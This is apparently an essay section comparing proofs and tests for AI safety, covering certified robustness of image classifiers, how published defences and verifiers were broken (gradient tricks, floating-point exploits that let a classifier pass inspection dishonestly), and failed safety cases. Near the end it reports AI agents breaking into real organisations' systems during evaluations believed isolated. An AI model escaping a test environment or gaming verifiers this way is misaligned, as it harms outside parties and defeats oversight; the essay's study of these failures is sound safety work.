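Researchers have also proved things about neural networks themselves. For about a decade they have used both proof and testing to make image classifiers resist small, malicious changes to a picture, so we can compare the results. An attacker who can inspect a network can usually alter a photo of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network labels it a cat. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

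Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. One is the largest change to any single colour value, with a common limit of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The other is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measured on a scale where 255 counts as 1. Under a distance limit of 1, an attacker can change one colour value by 255, or 100 values by about 25 each.

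A defence's tested accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly under every attack that its testers tried. Its certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly with a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed. The true figure lies between the two, because a better attack might lower the tested accuracy, and the certified accuracy may leave out pictures that are safe but that no one can prove safe.

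### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing can give certificates for any classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary "base" classifier f and a picture x. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every colour value and asks f to label each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give:

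g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Here ε is noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p(A) be the probability of the most likely label and p(B) the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p(A)) − Φ⁻¹(p(B)))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 90 per cent of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

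Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies "dog". We can then be 99.9 per cent confident that the true probability of "dog" is at least 90 per cent, so any other label has a probability of at most 10 per cent. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. This means g would still answer "dog" if an attacker changed one colour value by 163, or a thousand values by about 5 each.

We can see why by picturing the noisy copies as a cloud around the photo, with at least 90 per cent of the cloud in the region that f labels "dog". Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible region has a flat boundary, which must be at least 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre of the cloud. If the attacker moves the photo by less than that, the centre of the cloud stays on the "dog" side, and so does more than half of the cloud. The argument requires no knowledge of how f works.

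This certificate combines a proof with a random test. The test avoids the usual doubt about whether test cases resemble real use, because the theorem specifies exactly which noise to sample and the program generates it. But the number of samples limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8 times σ even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the certified radius, so a certified label can still be wrong. A real program can only estimate which label is most likely, so it abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to force it to abstain with a change inside the certified radius.

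Protection also costs accuracy. The table shows their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the best noise level for each distance.

| Distance resisted | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides details that the base classifier needs. Each ImageNet certificate also took 110 seconds to compute.

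### Defences that later tests broke

Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the network's error fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats. A defence that makes the gradient useless can therefore seem strong even though adversarial examples still exist.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. The defences had no proofs, and their developers claimed they resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Some defences cleaned up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. The researchers ran this step as normal but calculated the gradient as if the step left the picture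 unchanged, which was accurate enough to find adversarial examples.

The two defences that did not obscure gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to label them correctly. The better one had 47 per cent accuracy when attackers could change each colour value by about 8, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

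By 2020 nearly all developers were testing new defences with attacks designed for those defences, which almost nobody had done in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 published defences they studied. One defence kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to a picture made the output jump, and the gradient was misleading. Its developers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0 per cent accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the picture, and the accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent, lower than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

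Another defence was designed to detect adversarial examples, and its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4 per cent. The new attack made the classifier fail every time and was never detected. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, but adapted them more carefully to each defence.

These results give some evidence of how often skilled testers miss a weakness, which is usually hard to find out. In all 13 cases, the developers' own tests had missed a serious weakness. The true rate is presumably lower, because developers seldom publish a defence that fails their own tests, and Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas. But these cases are a good reason to distrust a developer's report that its own attacks failed.

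### Tested and certified accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training has survived and improved. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Their tested accuracies range from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent when each colour value can change by up to 8. The best is apparently the model that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places fifth in a public ranking, so the record is probably a little higher.

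Tested defences also reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that a group of defended CIFAR-10 models labelled 82 to 94 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.44 per cent for an ordinary reference model. Its figures for accuracy under attack come from a standard automated set of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate attacks tailored to a defence, so even a respected ranking gives only an upper limit on accuracy under attack.

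To certify robustness, many researchers now build networks with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change as the picture changes. Suppose a network scores "dog" 3 points above "cat", and a change of size 1 in the picture can reduce that lead by at most 2 points. Then no change smaller than 1.5 can switch the network's answer to "cat". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate requires running the network only once, whereas smoothing takes many thousands of runs. They write that ten years of work have narrowed the gap between certified and tested robustness.

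The gap is still large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends the method to networks with a billion parameters, compares certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 108/255, or about 0.42, an older network has a certified accuracy of 49.0 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures. LipNeXt does better than earlier methods on nearly every measure, but it does not beat the older network's certified accuracy at this distance.

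We can't compare 49.0 and 70.69 directly, because they measure accuracy against different kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8 produces a distance of 1.74, about four times the certified distance. But an attacker within the certified distance could change a single value by 108, far more than the tested limit of 8. Still, the tested models have higher accuracy, even though the attacks on them can be much larger. A developer who wants the most robust classifier would probably choose adversarial training, while one who needs a figure that no cleverer attack can lower would choose a certificate.

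### Certificates that assumed exact arithmetic

That last advantage depends on the certificate's assumptions, and many proofs wrongly treated the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. The more precise 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer in both formats, so the order of operations also matters.

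Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find adversarial examples that a verifier had "proved" impossible. They first darkened a picture until the verifier could only just certify it. They then had the verifier find the picture within the permitted distance that was closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to its colour values until rounding errors caused the real network to misclassify it.

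Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 pictures with five ways of running each network, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. They deliberately created borderline cases, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates were wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar attacks within certified distances, including some on very simple classifiers whose certificates should have been exact.

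Smoothing had the same weakness. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) wrote a one-line classifier for images with a single value. It subtracts 210/255 from the value, adds it back and checks whether the result has changed. It never would in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change it, so the check shows whether the value could have come from adding noise to 210/255. The standard method certified a radius of 1.26 around that point, although the smoothed classifier gives a different label at 0, which is 0.82 away.

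Voráček and Hein extended the trick to a classifier with 100 per cent certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use this to pass an official inspection, much as carmakers cheated on diesel emissions tests.

They also repaired the method by rounding the noisy picture to whole colour values and drawing those values directly from a distribution that the computer can sample almost perfectly. The only remaining assumption about randomness is that the computer has access to a fair coin. When the program reused the same noise for every picture, the repair raised the time per certificate for CIFAR-10 from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. The certified accuracies of the ordinary networks they tested hardly changed, so the old certificates for those networks had probably been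 about right, though nobody had proved it.

Other verifiers can be made sound by rounding every lower limit in the calculation down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always lies between them. This is another overapproximation, and some verifiers already used it. Jia and Rinard reject the alternative of proving safety for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that this margin is large enough.

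Even when a verifier rounds carefully, the network may behave differently on another computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a network for reading handwritten digits that contains a sum, like the one with 16,777,216, whose result depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The network was 98.11 per cent accurate in one format and 0.11 per cent accurate in the other. The accuracy of another of their networks depended on the order of additions. On one graphics processor set-up, it was 0.11 per cent accurate when it handled pictures one at a time and 98.11 per cent accurate when it handled them in batches of ten.

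Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier configurations, and all of them missed both the network that detected the number format and a hidden fault that only a few rare orders of addition would trigger, though none of the eight computing set-ups in the study triggered that fault. They offer no fix, but they think a sound verifier would need to know the number format, rounding rules and order of operations in use, and that a computer that always adds in the same order would make this much easier.

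A network's supplier would have to plant such a fault, but rounding can also break a mathematical property by accident. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used inside networks. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as the input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

The false certificates were narrower failures than those of the tested defences. They involved borderline pictures or specially built networks, whereas the attack on the defence with a reported accuracy of 50.0 per cent succeeded on nearly every picture. Researchers could also trace the false certificates to a specific assumption and, in several cases, replace it with a true one.

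### Changes that the certificate leaves out

Even a correct certificate covers only changes within its distance. An ImageNet photo at the usual resolution has 150,528 colour values. Brightening all of them by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 moves the photo a distance of about 1.5. Hardly anyone would see the difference, but certificates for a distance of 0.5 or 1 don't cover it. The classifier will probably still label the brighter photo correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

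Attackers can exploit the gap between a proof's specification and what people notice. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) includes the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. It makes changes that are large by the mathematical measure but hard for people to notice. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the specification was only a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Adversarial training has a similar limitation. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

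### Proofs built from an explanation of the network

The certificates above ignore how a network reaches its answers. Another line of research uses interpretability to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on every possible input. A computer can do this when the task is to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which has about 16.8 million possible inputs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has too many possible prompts to check, since the number of 100-token prompts alone has 470 digits.

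In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs about a model's performance by using an understanding of how the model works. They studied small, single-layer transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that pick the largest of several numbers. If researchers understand how such a model finds the largest number, they can check each part of the mechanism once instead of checking every combination of inputs. The study found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations lead to tighter limits on the model's performance. The method can therefore also measure the quality of an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out.

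The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Every explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of each. Suppose 100 such effects can each shift the model's output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they will mostly cancel and together shift the output by about 0.1. In the worst case, they all point the same way and shift it by 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost always be right, but the proof fails.

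Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical behaviour instead of the worst case, which would bring the method closer to testing. Like testing, the method already relies on a chosen set of inputs, because it puts a limit on average accuracy over that set. A proof that a model is right at least 95 per cent of the time doesn't show which inputs make up the other 5 per cent, or whether users will enter them more often than they appear in the chosen set.

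### Estimates of outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate the probability of outputs that ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss. They used small transformers, including one with two layers. The rare output was a particular next token, and the inputs included English and Spanish text and computer code.

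One approach to estimating the probability of a rare output uses importance sampling, but searches for inputs that produce the output instead of modifying the model. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Suppose a model produces the output only when an internal score exceeds 5, and that this score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in ordinary samples. The estimated probability is then about 3 in 10 million, even if nobody has ever seen the output.

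Importance sampling did better on average than extrapolation. In one model, the better of its two versions had an average error score of 2.2, compared with 3.8 for the better extrapolation method and 6.5 for guessing the same probability every time. In another model, the scores were 3.2, 4.9 and 6.9. The best method varied with the kind of input, so a developer can't rely on one method for every input.

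The newer paper *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, and its estimate is then zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the internal activity of language models has more extreme values than the fitted curves assume. The paper also describes splitting a rare event into more common steps, much as Phuong and colleagues did with their milestones, but it uses rising levels of a score as the steps.

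None of these estimates is a bound. An estimate of zero may mean only that the search failed, and this is the most dangerous error if a developer uses the estimate to justify a release.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

The image research supports the defenders of proof when the property is precisely stated. Certified figures were much more trustworthy than figures from the developers' own attacks, even though some certificates relied on false assumptions. If a company reports that its own red team couldn't break its chatbot's safeguards, it is in a similar position to the developers of the 13 broken defences, and outsiders may well find an attack it missed.

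Nobody has defined a robustness property for chatbots as clear as "the label stays the same within this distance" is for image classifiers. A tiny change to a photo should never change its label from dog to cat, but adding the word "not" to a question often should change the answer. An attacker can also reword a harmful request entirely while keeping its meaning. Even a certificate that a chatbot's answer stays the same wouldn't show that the answer is harmless.

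Model size limits certificates less than it limits proofs based on interpretability. Smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, and Lipschitz methods now work on models with a billion parameters. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues covered one-layer models on a toy task, so they don't show that anyone could explain a large language model well enough to prove much about it.

Guaranteed safe AI can avoid some of these problems by checking a network's outputs instead of the network. The verifier for the water tank only compares a temperature with 47, and a slightly larger safety margin would cover any rounding error. This is harder if the world model is itself a neural network, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect may be necessary in complex settings. Engineers would then have to prove properties of that network, and they could again face loose bounds and rounding errors, but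 without an agreed measure of distance.

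## Whether stated assumptions get checked or trusted

Many neural network certificates assumed that computers do exact arithmetic. Researchers eventually checked this assumption and could then repair some of the methods. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI expect people to check assumptions that are written down, while critics expect people to stop checking once they see the word "proved". No theorem can settle these predictions about behaviour, but we can at least look at what people did with the written assumptions in three safety arguments that failed, for a military aircraft, an airliner and a method of encryption.

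### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay in the fuselage and touched a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The bay had no automatic system for putting out fires.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a safety case, completed about 18 months before the fire. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

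The safety case did list a fire at this pipe, as hazard H73. According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left H73 "open" and "unclassified". It left 40 per cent of all the hazards open and did not tell its customer how many. The project team then classed the fire risk as "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports. Army Technology reports that the project team's leader told the inquest that an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

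The false premise was therefore explicit, and all three organisations could have checked it. The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at their base, RAF Kinloss, could have checked it too, but Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The argument was also faulty, because it reached a conclusion about safety while many of the hazards in the safety case were unresolved.

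Another assumption did more damage, and nobody had to justify it. Most of those involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They still believed this after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was finished.

Haddon-Cave said in the same speech that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says his report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. That is only partly fair, because people believed the Nimrod was safe before it had a safety case, which new regulations made compulsory in 2002, and the air force would probably have kept flying the same aircraft without one. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety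 case would have prevented the accident, and he recommended keeping the method. The accident better supports the claim that a bad safety case can waste the best chance of finding a fault than the claim that having no safety case would have been safer.

### The 737 MAX and the quick pilot

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and this happened on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

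Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classified this hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the classification determined how strict the design requirements would be. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists four assumptions about pilots behind this classification. Two of them were that pilots would act immediately to relieve any unusual force on the controls and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

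Boeing even tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it triggered the movement directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to recognise several problems at once.

The NTSB looked at three flights with this fault, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. One crew, on the flight before the Indonesian crash, eventually turned off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before the plane crashed.

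The reasoning was sound, since a fault that every pilot corrects at once is not a catastrophe, but the assumption that pilots would do so was wrong. Boeing could have checked it by simulating the sensor failure, and the FAA could have insisted on this. The FAA was best placed to challenge Boeing, but it would have had to challenge its own guidance, which had supplied the assumption. It had reason to, because a joint study by the FAA and the industry had warned in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

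After the first crash, the FAA still relied on pilots. In November 2018 it told crews what a faulty sensor might do and instructed them to follow the existing procedure. Four months later, flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did turn off the motor. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor appears to have been on again shortly before the crash.

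Writing the assumptions down helped, but only after two fatal accidents. The NTSB could compare the assumptions with the flight recordings and show which had failed. It could also ask the FAA to have manufacturers re-examine them for every other airliner type approved in the United States.

### The proof for OCB2

OCB2 is an encryption method meant to keep messages secret and let the receiver detect forgeries. It was proposed in 2004 with a mathematical proof of security, and an international standard included it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed how to forge messages that the receiver would always accept.

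The proof assumed that the underlying cipher, which scrambles one block of data at a time, is secure. The attack works with any cipher, so that assumption wasn't the problem. The mistake was in how the proof combined two results. The first showed that a building block made from the cipher is secure if an attacker can use it only according to certain rules. The second showed that OCB2 is secure if that building block is ideal. But an attacker can make OCB2 break those rules by submitting a forged message, so the first result doesn't apply.

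The simplest attack takes only a few steps. Let ⊕ mean combining two strings of bits in such a way that a string combined with itself cancels out. E is the cipher, A and B are secret masks, and n is a publicly known string that gives the length of a block. OCB2 encrypts a message with two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, as

C₁ = A ⊕ E(A ⊕ M₁)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(B ⊕ n)

The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message whose first block M₁ is equal to n. The attacker then sends the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ n, along with the number from which the receiver works out the masks. Because this block is now the last one, the receiver decrypts it by XORing it with E(A ⊕ n). C₁ already contains E(A ⊕ n), so the two copies cancel and leave A ⊕ n.

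To detect forgeries, the receiver combines this result with the mask A ⊕ B, encrypts it, and compares the output with the tag that came with the message. A cancels as well, so the correct tag is E(B ⊕ n). The attacker already knows this value, because it equals M₂ ⊕ C₂.

Other researchers quickly strengthened the attack. *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) showed that an attacker who can get texts of their choice encrypted and decrypted can also read messages. By the time the researchers published their combined results in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), they understood that OCB2 would be removed from the international standards.

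Anyone with the training to read the proof could have found the mistake. Cryptographers had studied OCB2 extensively and copied its proof strategy for other methods, but missed the flaw for more than a decade. Inoue and Minematsu write that people widely believed OCB2 was secure "thanks to the provable security proofs". Of the three cases, this one supports the critics best, because the confidence came from the proof rather than from a long record of safe use.

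The OCB2 flaw is weaker evidence against proofs that a computer checks. With a proof checker, no one could have used the first result without proving that OCB2 keeps to the building block's rules, and no such proof exists. Researchers also continued to rely on proof after the flaw was found. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues proposed repairs to OCB2 and gave proofs that the repairs work.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

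Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the problems she identifies, starting with confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Haddon-Cave similarly called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because people used them to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

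Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. When a member of a system safety mailing list mentioned this, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aviation designs didn't suffer badly from the same bias. In another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, the writer had seen no systematic bias among assessors working with safety cases, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems.

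Ladkin's question now has an answer in the 737 MAX. The FAA and Boeing shared an untested belief about pilots, much as we would expect from Leveson's suggestion. But this happened in civil aviation, the field Ladkin had offered as a counterexample, so the problem isn't limited to safety cases.

Even people who favour safety cases take confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider it a credible risk, though they reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

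Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, is meant to counteract the bias by requiring developers to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim may be false or a step in the argument may not follow. Developers record each defeater in the safety case and then refute it, change the design or openly accept the remaining risk. They also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false.

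If Boeing had worked this way, someone might have noted beside its assumption of quick pilot reactions that a faulty sensor sets off other alarms, which could delay the crew. The simulator test could not have refuted this objection because the test did not include those alarms. Boeing would have had to run a better test or admit that the question was open.

The method depends on someone thinking of the right defeater. A team that already believes its aircraft is safe may list a few weak ones and refute them all, which will make the safety case look more thorough. Haddon-Cave repeats a related warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that elaborate diagrams of an argument can make authors and readers overconfident.

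Independent review is the other usual remedy, but reviewers can be independent without being critical. QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, is one example. OCB2 had independent readers around the world for 14 years before people trying to break it found the flaw. OpenAI's training guidelines at least assign a colleague the job of looking for flaws.

### False reassurance from tests

People also put too much trust in heuristic assurance. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviews how companies and researchers test AI systems by attacking them. The purpose was often vague, and the exercises differed in what they examined, who took part, what resources the testers had and what happened to the results. Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater",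 precautions that look reassuring but don't make anyone safer. A company that says it has "red-teamed" a model may have spent an afternoon on it or several months, so the term can mislead people in the same way as "guaranteed".

Testers can also fail to check their own assumptions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations. In August OpenAI published a technical report on an evaluation in which its agents had attacked another company's systems. Both developers had believed these tests were isolated from the outside world. A tester could have checked for a simple set-up mistake by trying to reach an outside computer from within the test, but it is harder to rule out an escape route that only a very capable agent would find.

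Neither incident involved a safety proof, so formal methods can't be the only reason people leave assumptions unchecked. But the mistaken belief was about the test environment, and running the tests caused the harm. The incidents therefore don't show that a good test score misled anyone about a model.

### The missing experiments

The Nimrod, the 737 MAX and OCB2 are well known because they went wrong. When somebody questions a written assumption and corrects it in time, there is usually no official inquiry, so we can't infer from these three failures how often people check. Some people do check, such as the seL4 developers, who tested code that their proof assumes is correct.

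Researchers could get a fairer picture by running an experiment in which several hundred engineers assess the same system, which depends on a false assumption. One group would get a proof with the assumption listed beneath it, another would get a test report that includes the assumption, and a third would get a test report that omits it. The researchers would count how many people in each group noticed the mistake and how many decided that the system no longer needed a human inspector.

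There is little direct evidence of this kind about labels such as "verified". Psychologists have long studied how people rely on automated advice, but that is different from dropping a safeguard because of a proof. Research on safety cases doesn't provide this evidence either. Habli and colleagues observe that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work and are worth the cost. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* similarly criticizes proponents of methods for calculating how far to trust an argument, who usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

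In the invented drone example, whether the proved system was safer on average than the tested one depended on how many companies stopped reviewing flight plans. Nobody knows whether the real share would be 1 per cent or 50, so neither supporters of proof nor supporters of testing can claim that the evidence about human behaviour supports them.

### Getting someone to check

The three cases do suggest some practices that would make a check more likely, although nobody has tested them in an experiment.

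An assumption is easier to check if it describes something observable that could turn out false. "Pilots will respond appropriately" is hard to test. A tester would know what to simulate and what counts as failure if the assumption were "Nine crews out of ten will turn off the motor within ten seconds of a sensor failure, with every resulting alarm sounding" (the numbers are invented). The NTSB similarly recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them. For the water tank, the builder should cause the faults that might make the thermometer read low, rather than just type a low reading into the controller.

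The people who work with the system should see the assumptions and help write them. Haddon-Cave recommended that front-line crews and maintainers have a major role in drawing up safety cases. He also wanted the documents to be short and easy to understand, and to be called "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. If a world model has 200 assumptions, its documentation should begin with a short list of the most dangerous ones, because few mechanics or grid engineers will read all of it.

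Reviewers should report how they tried to disprove an assumption, not only that they approved it. A former railway inspector told an earlier British inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of finding out what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, recommends questions such as "Can you show me?" and praises the awkward person at the back of the meeting. A company could also pay outsiders for every false assumption they find.

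Some checks don't have to depend on anyone's persistence. A proof checker can reject a result whose conditions nobody has established, a check that OCB2's proof lacked. A rule against approval while any serious hazard is open would have stopped the Nimrod's safety case from passing with H73 unresolved. For assumptions that no computer can check, a permit to operate could expire unless somebody retests them, and it could lapse immediately after a warning like the burst duct in 2004.
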